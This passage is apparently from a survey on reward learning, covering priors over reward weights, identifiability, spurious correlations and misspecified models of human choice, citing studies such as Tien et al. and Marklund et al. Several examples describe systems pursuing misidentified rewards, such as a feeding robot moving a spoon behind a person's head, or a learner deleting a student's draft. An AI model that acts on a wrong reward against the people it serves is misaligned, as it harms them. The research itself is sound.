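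Reward models often fail to meet the other conditions. Some features vary in nearly every comparison and others in very few, so some reward weights are estimated much more precisely than others. Tan (2015), in *Improved minimax estimation of a multivariate normal mean under heteroscedasticity*, explains that two standard extensions of James–Stein work in opposite ways when precision is unequal. Efron and Morris's method shrinks the noisiest estimates most, as a Bayesian would if equally confident in the prior guess for every weight. Berger's method shrinks them least, and guarantees a worst-case error no higher than that of the data-only estimate. Tan proposes an estimator that keeps this guarantee and comes close to the lowest average error possible under a normal prior. All of these methods require a finite data-only estimate, which a large reward model with few comparisons usually lacks.

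### Errors that change a decision

In Choi and Kim's grid worlds, more accurate reward weights didn't always produce better behaviour. For example, suppose people give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1. Answer X scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, while answer Y scores 0.8 and 1. The true rewards are 2 for X and 2.6 for Y, so Y is better.

One reward model doubles both reward weights, to 4 and 2. Its squared error is 5, but it still ranks Y first because doubling both weights doesn't change the order. Another model has weights of 2 and −0.2 and ranks X first, even though its squared error is only 1.44.

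When the guesses are all zero, James–Stein multiplies every reward weight by the same number. As long as that number is positive, the estimates become more accurate on average, but every decision stays the same. An L2 penalty has the same effect when the data measure all the reward weights independently and equally well. To improve decisions, a prior has to change the reward weights relative to one another. The weights' overall scale still affects the predicted probabilities of people's choices.

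*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes a similar problem in choosing the best candidates from a pool, such as job applicants or language models. Ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the pool's average quality. Learning this average makes the estimate of every candidate more certain but doesn't help to choose between them. A method that values any reduction in uncertainty would therefore overvalue ratings. Goldberger and Rudi instead judge a selection by how much quality it loses compared with the best possible one. By this measure, choosing X over Y loses 0.6 in quality.

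### Confident about some features, open about others

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested priors by the behaviour they led to. In one simulated scene, a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person. In another, it carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene has four features that matter, such as the distance to the person, and four distractors, such as the distance to a sponge or an apple.

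A simulated teacher first gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two important features. The robot then asked which of two movements the teacher preferred. The standard method started this stage with everything it had inferred from the demonstrations, including misleading conclusions about the neglected features.

Merker and colleagues' informed prior treated the features differently:

- For features that the teacher seemed to have demonstrated well, it kept the estimates and their precision.
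- For features that the teacher seemed to have neglected, it discarded the estimates and used a flat prior.
- For features that a language model judged irrelevant, it held the reward weights close to zero.

An oracle version knew which features the teacher had really neglected, whereas the informed prior had to infer this from patterns in the demonstrations.

The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 movements it ranked highest. The informed prior beat the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

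A prior that only held the irrelevant reward weights near zero performed better than the standard prior but worse than the informed one. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding bad evidence about the neglected features. Similarly, in the five-weight example, a designer who distrusted the one bad guess could keep the benefit of the other four.

The informed prior did worse when it misidentified a feature. In some coffee scenes, it treated height above the table as neglected although the teacher had demonstrated that feature well. The prior then replaced a useful estimate with zero, so the robot lagged behind the oracle version until it had asked enough questions to recover the lost information.

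Wrongly labeling an important feature irrelevant would probably be harder to correct, because the prior would hold its reward weight near zero with some confidence. This mistake is more likely because the language model is instructed to label a feature irrelevant whenever its importance is unclear. A flat prior would be a safer default for doubtful features, although the robot might need to ask more questions.

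Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two coffee tasks under every condition. The informed prior again led to significantly better behaviour, but the researchers gave it the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. They also told participants what the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop. The result is therefore better evidence about how well people can convey a known goal than about learning their own preferences.

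One test used a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard method than with the informed prior. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the methods led to similar behavior. The available movements varied widely in blade direction, so it was easy to find comparisons that taught the robot about it.

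### How strong a prior to use

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, varied the strength of priors when ranking image-compression systems from people's choices. They compared a standard Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry with their own model, BBQ, which also estimates how often each rater makes a real judgement instead of guessing. The IHQ dataset has 28 systems and 112 raters, and ConHa has 8 systems and 40 raters. They repeatedly resampled the raters and checked how often each model's top system matched the top system in a reference ranking.

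Both models put a Gamma prior, with a shape and a rate parameter, on the systems' scores. Changing the rate only rescales all the scores together, and Bradley–Terry depends on their ratios, so the ranking shouldn't change. The results differed by up to about four percentage points between rates, presumably because of noise from the resampling.

The prior's shape made a large difference to the standard model. In the fitting procedure, a shape of 5 adds 4 imaginary wins to each system's total, and a shape of 100 adds 99. The average system in IHQ had about 146 real wins. Raising the shape from 5 to 100 increased the model's success at finding the best IHQ system from 76.9% to 99.5%, but slightly reduced the agreement between its full ranking and the reference, from 0.924 to 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

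Aczel and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold across a broad range of priors. However, at a shape of 5, BBQ found the best IHQ system 99.1% of the time, so a stronger prior let the simpler model catch up. On ConHa, the same change to the simpler model's prior cut BBQ's lead from 21 points to 5.5. A comparison between two reward-learning methods can depend heavily on the prior each one uses.

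BBQ also needs a prior for the raters' reliability, the share of their choices that are real judgements. The table shows how often BBQ found the best system under four such priors. For scale, the average rater made fewer than 40 comparisons.

| Average reliability under the prior | Size of the prior | Best system found, IHQ | Best system found, ConHa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100.0% | 71.2% |
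| 83% (default) | 12 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| 99% | 202 | 80.1% | 58.6% |
| 80% | 250 | 99.5% | 76.0% |

BBQ did little better than the model that ignores reliability when it was given a strong prior that nearly every choice is a real judgement. An even stronger prior centred on 80% worked well. As with priors over a single number, a strong prior did serious damage only when it was also centred on a poor guess.

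### When the prior favours a nearly correct answer

An earlier paper, *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), placed the prior on whole reward rankings. People watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score. A neural network used their facial expressions to infer which of the three rewards belonged to each event, a choice among six possible rankings.

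Cui and colleagues started the inference from six priors and repeated each test 100 times. One prior was uniform, and the others put extra probability on the correct ranking, the completely reversed ranking or the second-best ranking, which put passengers first but swapped the two kinds of collision. With enough reactions, the inference recovered the true ranking from four of the six priors. The prior that gave the second-best ranking a probability of 0.9 was the hardest to overcome.

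That prior leaves a probability of 0.1 to split evenly among the other five rankings, so the correct one starts at 0.02, a disadvantage of 45 to 1. A prior of 0.9 on the completely reversed ranking would create the same disadvantage, but happy reactions to passengers would soon count against it. The second-best ranking also predicts those reactions. Only the difference between people's responses to the two kinds of collision can rule it out, and Cui and colleagues found that the facial gestures around them were strikingly similar. How long a wrong ranking stays favored therefore depends on both its prior probability and how well the feedback can distinguish it from the correct one.

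The mistake would often have little effect on the taxi's behaviour. Under either ranking, the taxi would seek out passengers and avoid collisions where it could. But if it had to hit something, the wrong ranking would make it hit the parked car. Cui and colleagues recommended starting from a uniform prior when there is no good reason to favour a particular ranking.

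## What preference data cannot correct

Comparisons can correct a mistake in the prior only if the mistake leads to wrong predictions about those comparisons. Designers often defend a doubtful prior by saying that enough data will overwhelm it, and this is roughly true for a single preference rate. In the earlier example, a misplaced prior worth 20 comparisons raised the error by only 3% once there were 1,000 real ones. But if two rewards always predict the same choices, more comparisons can't distinguish them, and which one the model learns depends on the prior.

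### When data overwhelm a prior

A reward is identified if every other reward predicts a different pattern of feedback. Suppose the true reward is identified, the human model is correct, and the prior gives some probability to rewards close to the true one. Then, under mild technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true reward as comparisons accumulate, so two designers who start with different priors of this kind end up with almost the same estimate.

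The result may not hold if any of these conditions fails. If the prior gives the true reward a probability of zero, no amount of data can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by zero. If the model of the human is wrong, the posterior may settle on the wrong reward. And if the reward isn't identified, the posterior can only narrow to a set of rewards.

To see why it stops, split the reward into two parts. Let s be the part that determines people's choices and u an unidentified direction, a change in the reward that leaves the probability of all observable feedback the same. The likelihood depends only on s, so

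P(s, u | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | s) × P(s) × P(u | s)

Dividing by the posterior probability of s leaves

P(u | s, feedback) = P(u | s)

Once s is known, the belief about u is exactly what the prior implied for that value of s. As data arrive, the estimate of u can change, but only because the estimate of s changes and the prior links the two.

### Accuracy and length

Suppose a reward model gives one weight to an answer's accuracy and another to its length. In every comparison, the more accurate answer is also longer, by one unit of length for each unit of accuracy. We can then learn only the sum of the two weights from people's choices. If that sum is 3, weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 5 and −2 all fit the choices equally well.

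Two designers both guess a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. The data require the weights to sum to 3, so each designer must add a total of 2. With independent Gaussian priors, the posterior divides this 2 between the weights in proportion to their prior variances. The first designer is equally unsure of both weights, so each rises by 1, giving 2 for accuracy and 1 for length. The second is nearly certain that length is worthless, and gives the length weight a variance of 0.01 and the accuracy weight a variance of 1. The length weight then rises by only 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02, so the final weights are 2.98 for accuracy and 0.02 for length.

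| | Equally unsure of both weights | Nearly certain that length is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weight after infinite data | 2 | 2.98 |
| Length weight after infinite data | 1 | 0.02 |
| Predicted preference for an answer one unit more accurate and one unit longer | 95% | 95% |
| Predicted preference for a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one | 27% | 95% |

The last row compares an answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for length with one that scores 0 for accuracy and 3 for length. The unsure designer's reward model gives them 2 and 3, so it ranks the long, inaccurate answer higher. The confident designer's model gives them 2.98 and 0.06. A test on new comparisons of the usual kind would not reveal this disagreement, because both models make identical predictions on those comparisons.

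The designers also differ in how much doubt they report. Even with infinite data, the unsure designer's length weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, which correctly shows that the data haven't determined the weight. The confident designer's has a standard deviation of 0.10, and all of that confidence comes from the prior.

Comparisons between equally accurate answers of different lengths would identify the length weight. If its true value is 1 and the answers differ by one unit, about 10 such comparisons would influence the estimate as much as the unsure designer's prior does. It would take about 500 to match the confident designer's prior.

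Leaving out the prior doesn't solve the problem. Every pair of weights that adds up to 3 has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer and the result depends on the training procedure. In this example, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the starting weights never changes. If it starts from 1 and 0, it finishes at 2 and 1, just like the unsure designer, but if it starts from 0 and 0, it finishes at 1.5 and 1.5.

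### Which comparisons determine the weights

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the usual condition for identifying a linear reward under Bradley–Terry: the feature differences between compared answers must span the whole feature space. In the accuracy-and-length example, these differences all lie along one line. When there are no features and each item has its own score, a chain of comparisons must link all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, where a dataset may contain comparisons only within each domain. If people compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their choices may not show how a poem should score against a program.

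*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this condition as a matter of degree. It shows that fitting Bradley–Terry to unlimited data recovers the choice probabilities for the pairs people compare, provided the model can represent them. How well the fit carries over to other pairs depends on a quantity called connectivity. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction they cover worst. The paper's upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity. In the accuracy-and-length example, connectivity is zero, so the bound is infinite.

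Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but near-perfect correlation is almost as bad. If the differences in accuracy and length have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, each comparison carries about 200 times less information about the difference between the weights than about their sum. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then provides as much information about that difference as 500 comparisons provide about the sum. More data will eventually correct a wrong prior, but this may take more comparisons than any developer's budget allows.

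Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and evaluating them all on separate comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The two datasets that concentrate on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP, with roughly 5 times the connectivity of HH-RLHF and 18 times that of PKU-SafeRLHF, reached 78%, although its reward model separated the answers less widely. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, with less connectivity than SHP. Four datasets are too few to establish much, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat HH-RLHF despite having far lower connectivity. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

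For a linear reward, connectivity depends on which answers people compare, not on which they choose. A designer can therefore look for poorly covered directions before paying for any judgements.

### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Demonstrations have their own ambiguities. In early work on inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell (2000) noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever an expert does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback unchanged, assuming infinite data and a correct human model.

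One such change is potential shaping. It adds a bonus when an agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount on future rewards and Φ any function of the state. Over a whole sequence of actions, the bonuses and deductions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Potential shaping is therefore harmless for a system that only has to find the best plan, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a designer needn't resolve an ambiguity that doesn't affect the intended use.

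Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road that always earns 4 points, or a shortcut that is clear half the time. The true reward is 10 for a clear shortcut and 0 for a blocked one. A learned reward with those values reversed gives the shortcut the same average of 5, so both rewards send the robot down the shortcut. But if the robot moves to a city where the shortcut is clear only 20% of the time, the shortcut's true average falls to 2 while its learned average rises to 8, so the robot keeps taking the shortcut when it should take the main road.

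Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and deployment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any expected value. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, and the ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Most of the danger also disappears if a person supplies the obvious belief that a clear road is better than a blocked one.

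Comparisons can, in principle, reveal much more than demonstrations. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including a single step against nothing, and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their choice frequencies determine the reward for every possible step. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal less, because they show which option is better but not by how much. Real datasets are far less complete, and people's mistakes don't follow the model exactly.

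Feedback from several environments also narrows the possibilities. In the robot's case, watching an expert in both cities would show that the reward was reversed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests using experiments to observe how people's behaviour changes with their surroundings.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

Watching people in more environments helps only if the observer knows how those people turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined the case where the observer lacks that knowledge.

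1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward, which is what they want, and a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.
2. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then adds nothing.
3. Any reward fits this behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into the same actions. Someone who always orders cake may love cake and choose well. They may also hate cake and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and order by reflex.
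4. The natural remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.
5. Any explanation is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person gains a point for doing whatever they in fact do. In the last, they lose a point for it and seek out the loss.
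6. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a little extra code. Every sensible explanation therefore has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and pursues it perversely.
7. The sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it must account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

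If all of this is right, a simplicity prior favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one, even with complete knowledge of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about absurd and reversed explanations, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The last step is only a conjecture, which they support with evidence about human judgement. Even without that step, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

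One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. In a suitably chosen language, the sensible explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but a designer would already need to know the sensible explanation to choose such a language, so the choice would itself be a human-supplied prior.

The problem also seems like it should be solvable, because people infer what others want every day and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about wants and rationality that they did not learn from observation. This is a good reply, and it is encouraging for reward learning because it suggests that people already have workable priors.

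Another suggestion is to ask people what they want, but answering a question is also behaviour, and treating the answer as evidence means assuming that people know what they want and say so. That assumption is often reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes what people say about their own values.

The absurd explanations do no harm when imitation is enough, since a system that rewards itself for doing whatever the person would have done will imitate the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a noisy version, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly even though it isn't the true one. The explanations do harm when a system is supposed to outperform people or work in unfamiliar conditions, which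 are the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour.

In practice, reward learning rules out the reversed explanation by assuming, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people choose the better option more often than not. This normative assumption is sensible, but no number of observed choices can confirm it.

A less extreme version of the problem arises with ordinary annotators. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

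default + attention × reward difference

An annotator's default may be a habit, such as favouring a familiar format. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that most annotators missed. If defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward fits the choices. Xing concludes that neither a prior nor more labels can recover the reward without some restriction that separates the reward from the effects of attention and defaults. A prior can supply such a restriction, but the choices don't show whether the restriction is correct.

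Measuring response times may help more than collecting more labels. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference between the bars, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task had a correct answer and involved no values, so it doesn't show how well response times would work for comparing essays or advice.

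### Features that accompany what people want

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) showed that a reward model can pass its tests and still reward a robot for the wrong behavior. Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The models were 93% to 98% accurate on new comparisons. The table shows how often robots succeeded when trained on the learned reward and on the true one.

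| Task | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples, and very few comparisons showed it behind the head. In front of the person, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front, negative behind) rise and fall together, so the training data did little to distinguish the two features. The reward model learned to minimise the signed difference. As a result, the robot got the most reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head, far more than for proper feeding.

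Human knowledge helped in some cases, but the useful prior differed between tasks. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed features they knew were irrelevant, such as the speed of the arm's joints. Removing a feature amounts to a prior that fixes its weight at zero. Such a prior didn't help in the feeding task, where the spoon's position was relevant but the model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and reward. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger model solved the problem, but adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch raised performance sharply.

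Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026), Moya, Semendinger and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose between hotels using direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age closely tracked quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels like those in the training data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked quality, and 64% when they pointed to the worse hotel.

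A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, gives the clearest evidence about the effect of adding data. A small neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that irrelevant features typically keep some weight even with infinite data. Their proof assumes that the feature differences span every direction, so the data identify a single set of weights, but those weights are wrong. As data accumulated, they would gradually override a designer's correct prior belief that lobby size doesn't matter. But if people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly and depend only on the relevant features, Pukdee and colleagues' recovery result implies that the weight on lobby size eventually reaches zero.

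Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in irrelevant ways, and labelling the winner at random. Ties supply the missing comparisons. With them, the hotel model still scored 92% on familiar hotels, and it reached 83% without the correlation and 87% with it reversed. However, the random labels don't come from people, and someone has to decide that the two options are equally good, so ties are a human-supplied prior in the form of data. In the accuracy-and-length example, random labels on equally accurate answers would push the length weight towards zero whether or not people like long answers. Asking people to judge those pairs would instead measure how much weight they give to length.

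### Where a prior matters most

A prior can help most in an unidentified direction, because the real comparisons do not constrain the estimate there. Even a weak prior therefore determines the estimate completely.

Knowing the general shape of a preference can be enough to improve an estimate of it. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) estimated how much a simulated investor valued different amounts of money from noisy choices between lotteries. They required the value to rise with the amount, and each extra unit to add no more than the one before. These constraints improved on an estimate from the choices alone. Chen and Liu's guarantees still depend on which lotteries the investor sees. And if a real investor enjoyed taking risks, the constraints would rule that out however many choices the investor made.

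The belief that length is worthless is a plausible prior that can do harm. Reward models are known to overrate long answers, so developers have good reason to correct for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues about two common corrections, balancing the lengths in the training data and modelling length separately from quality. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

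A developer with comparisons like those in the accuracy-and-length example would never discover such an error, because the reward model would still predict every choice correctly. When the data can't test a belief, it is safer to use a wide prior, or to report the range of results from a class of priors, until someone collects comparisons that can test it. In the example, these would be pairs of equally accurate answers with different lengths. The developer would learn more about length from a few dozen of these pairs than from another million of the usual kind.

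## Assumptions about how people choose

Enough data can correct many wrong priors over rewards, but if the model of how people choose is wrong, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong rewards.

The usual model of human choice is noisy rationality, the exponential rule from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With two options, it has the Bradley–Terry form. Its parameter β, which is 1 in Bradley–Terry, measures how consistently people choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always take the best option. Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes the better option is always the more likely choice. People also make mistakes that lean consistently in one direction.

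Suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth 1.6 to someone and a snack is worth 1. Dinner takes an hour, and this person is impatient, so when choosing, they value it at only half that, or 0.8. Dinner then seems worth 0.2 less than the snack, and they choose it 45% of the time. A learner that knows the snack's value but not the impatience concludes that dinner is worth 0.8. The standard error of this estimate is 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. By then the true value of 1.6 is 40 standard errors from the estimate, and a system trained on the estimate would keep serving snacks.

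Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that wrongly assumes the student is impatient might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

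Sometimes no reward function fits people's choices exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry then recovers the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so the result depends on which pairs the dataset includes. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the dataset has equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model gives A, B, and C equal rewards. Without the comparisons between C and A, it ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C when only 30% do.

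### How accurate a human model must be

No human model will be perfect, so reward learning is dependable only if small errors in the model cause small errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about whether this holds. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed choice probabilities, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They also assume that the reward is identified, so the theorems don't address the problem of unidentified directions.

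The pessimistic theorem covers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any dataset, any assumed human model and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The recorded actions are also the most likely ones for that person. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error is more than half the square of the largest possible distance between two rewards. That bound is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of the range has a squared error of at most a quarter of that square. But in their proof the true reward can lie anywhere in the range, so the error can be about as large as the range allows.

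The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts, except that they strongly favour tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but maximum likelihood uses only the recorded actions. In one example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward parameter near 0 favours low numbers. The hypothetical person has a parameter near 0 but strongly favours a tiny interval around 1. If the dataset is the single action 1, the learner wrongly infers a parameter near 1.

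Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this case is contrived. The bias has to fall on exactly the recorded actions, which the person would rarely take. New demonstrations from the same person would almost certainly not include the biased actions and would give a better estimate. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable person, but it is poor evidence about ordinary biases such as impatience.

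The optimistic theorem adds a condition and gets a guarantee:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × divergence between true and assumed behaviour

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of a choice, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere, for both the real person and the model. The proof compares the log-likelihood of the data under the true and assumed human models. Each log-likelihood curve peaks at the reward estimate under that model. Because both curves bend downwards at a rate of at least c, their peaks can be far apart only if the curves differ substantially in height, and the divergence limits that difference.

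The table applies the theorem to the dinner example with unlimited data, assuming that dinner is worth between 0 and 2. In that case c is about 0.05.

| Share of dinner's worth that the learner thinks the person counts | Inferred value of dinner | Squared error | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.80 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 50% (correct) | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

The limit is informative when the human model is nearly right. When the model ignores impatience altogether, the limit is 3.2, which is almost useless because squared errors in this range cannot exceed 4.

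Log-concavity implies that once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. This is plausible for many choices, but Hong and colleagues found a counterexample in a small grid where moving up is best if the goal's reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. When a reward has several weights, a single comparison leaves some combinations of them undetermined, so the condition can hold only on average over a dataset, and c will be small if the comparisons have low connectivity.

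Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for two common biases, false beliefs about what one's actions will do and undervaluing the future. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers are very large. With their gridworld's settings, the limit for false beliefs is at least 75,000 times the error in those beliefs. The evidence that ordinary biases do limited harm therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

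### Tests in gridworlds and a landing game

In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some versions of the person underestimated this risk, and others undervalued the future. The learner assumed the person was noisily rational with neither bias, and estimated the goal's value. Larger biases led to larger errors, but the error in the reward was small whenever the learner's model of the person diverged only slightly from the person's actual behavior.

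The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was from the actions of simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then had ten people play a simplified version of the game, trained a network to imitate their pooled play, and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. The network often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as they shifted the assumed human model from near-optimal play towards this network.

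This is encouraging, but the experiments were designed so that the shift ended at the correct model. Researchers who improve a human model in practice may fix one bias and leave another that used to offset it. Each experiment also estimated only one number, so they don't test what happens when a bias affects several reward weights at once.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter standard. They asked which incorrect models of how people choose still guarantee, given unlimited demonstrations, a learned reward with exactly the same optimal behaviour as the true reward.

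A learner that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best behaviour as long as people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever mistakes they make. The impatient diner violates this condition by choosing the snack more often than dinner. If the learned reward must also rank all the inferior behaviours correctly, the assumption can be wrong only about β.

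None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the result for discount rates surprising, because researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily.

This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, whose limits for the same kinds of error shrink smoothly to zero, because an exact guarantee fails if even one possible reward leads to the wrong behaviour. In the dinner example, a learner that assumes a share of 60% instead of 50% infers that dinner is worth five-sixths of its true value. It wrongly prefers the snack only if dinner's true value is between 1 and 1.2, losing at most 0.2 in value. Skalse and Abate also expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct behaviour.

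A prior over rewards can sometimes make up for a wrong model of how people choose. If designers know that only one event earns any reward, for instance, the discount rate does not affect which behaviour is best, so getting it wrong may do no harm.

For ordinary biases, the optimistic theorem is the better guide, because designers will never have an exact human model and need one that is close enough. However, the theorem bounds only the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards, so the resulting harm can't be bounded without knowing where a system will operate.

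### Mistaking means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an environment of this kind. Their first example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them to be healthy. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. People judge a clip of behaviour partly by what it is likely to lead to, but standard reward learning assumes they judge it only by the reward it contains.

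Their main example has three states. The system starts in a state with a reward of 0, and its attempts to leave rarely succeed, say 1% of the time. When one does, the system reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a reward of, say, 100. From the goal it returns to the start. The best policy always moves on and earns an average reward of 0.97 per step.

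Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the stepping stone instead of −1, an error of 6 on a scale that reaches 100. Under this reward, staying on the stone earns 5 per step, while continuing to the goal, which is the best behaviour under the true reward, averages about 1. The system therefore stays on the stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

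Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this effect when the goal is valuable enough and revisiting it is hard enough. More data doesn't help. If people judge short clips by immediate reward plus expected future reward, fitting Bradley–Terry to unlimited comparisons assigns each state its expected future reward instead of its own reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two.

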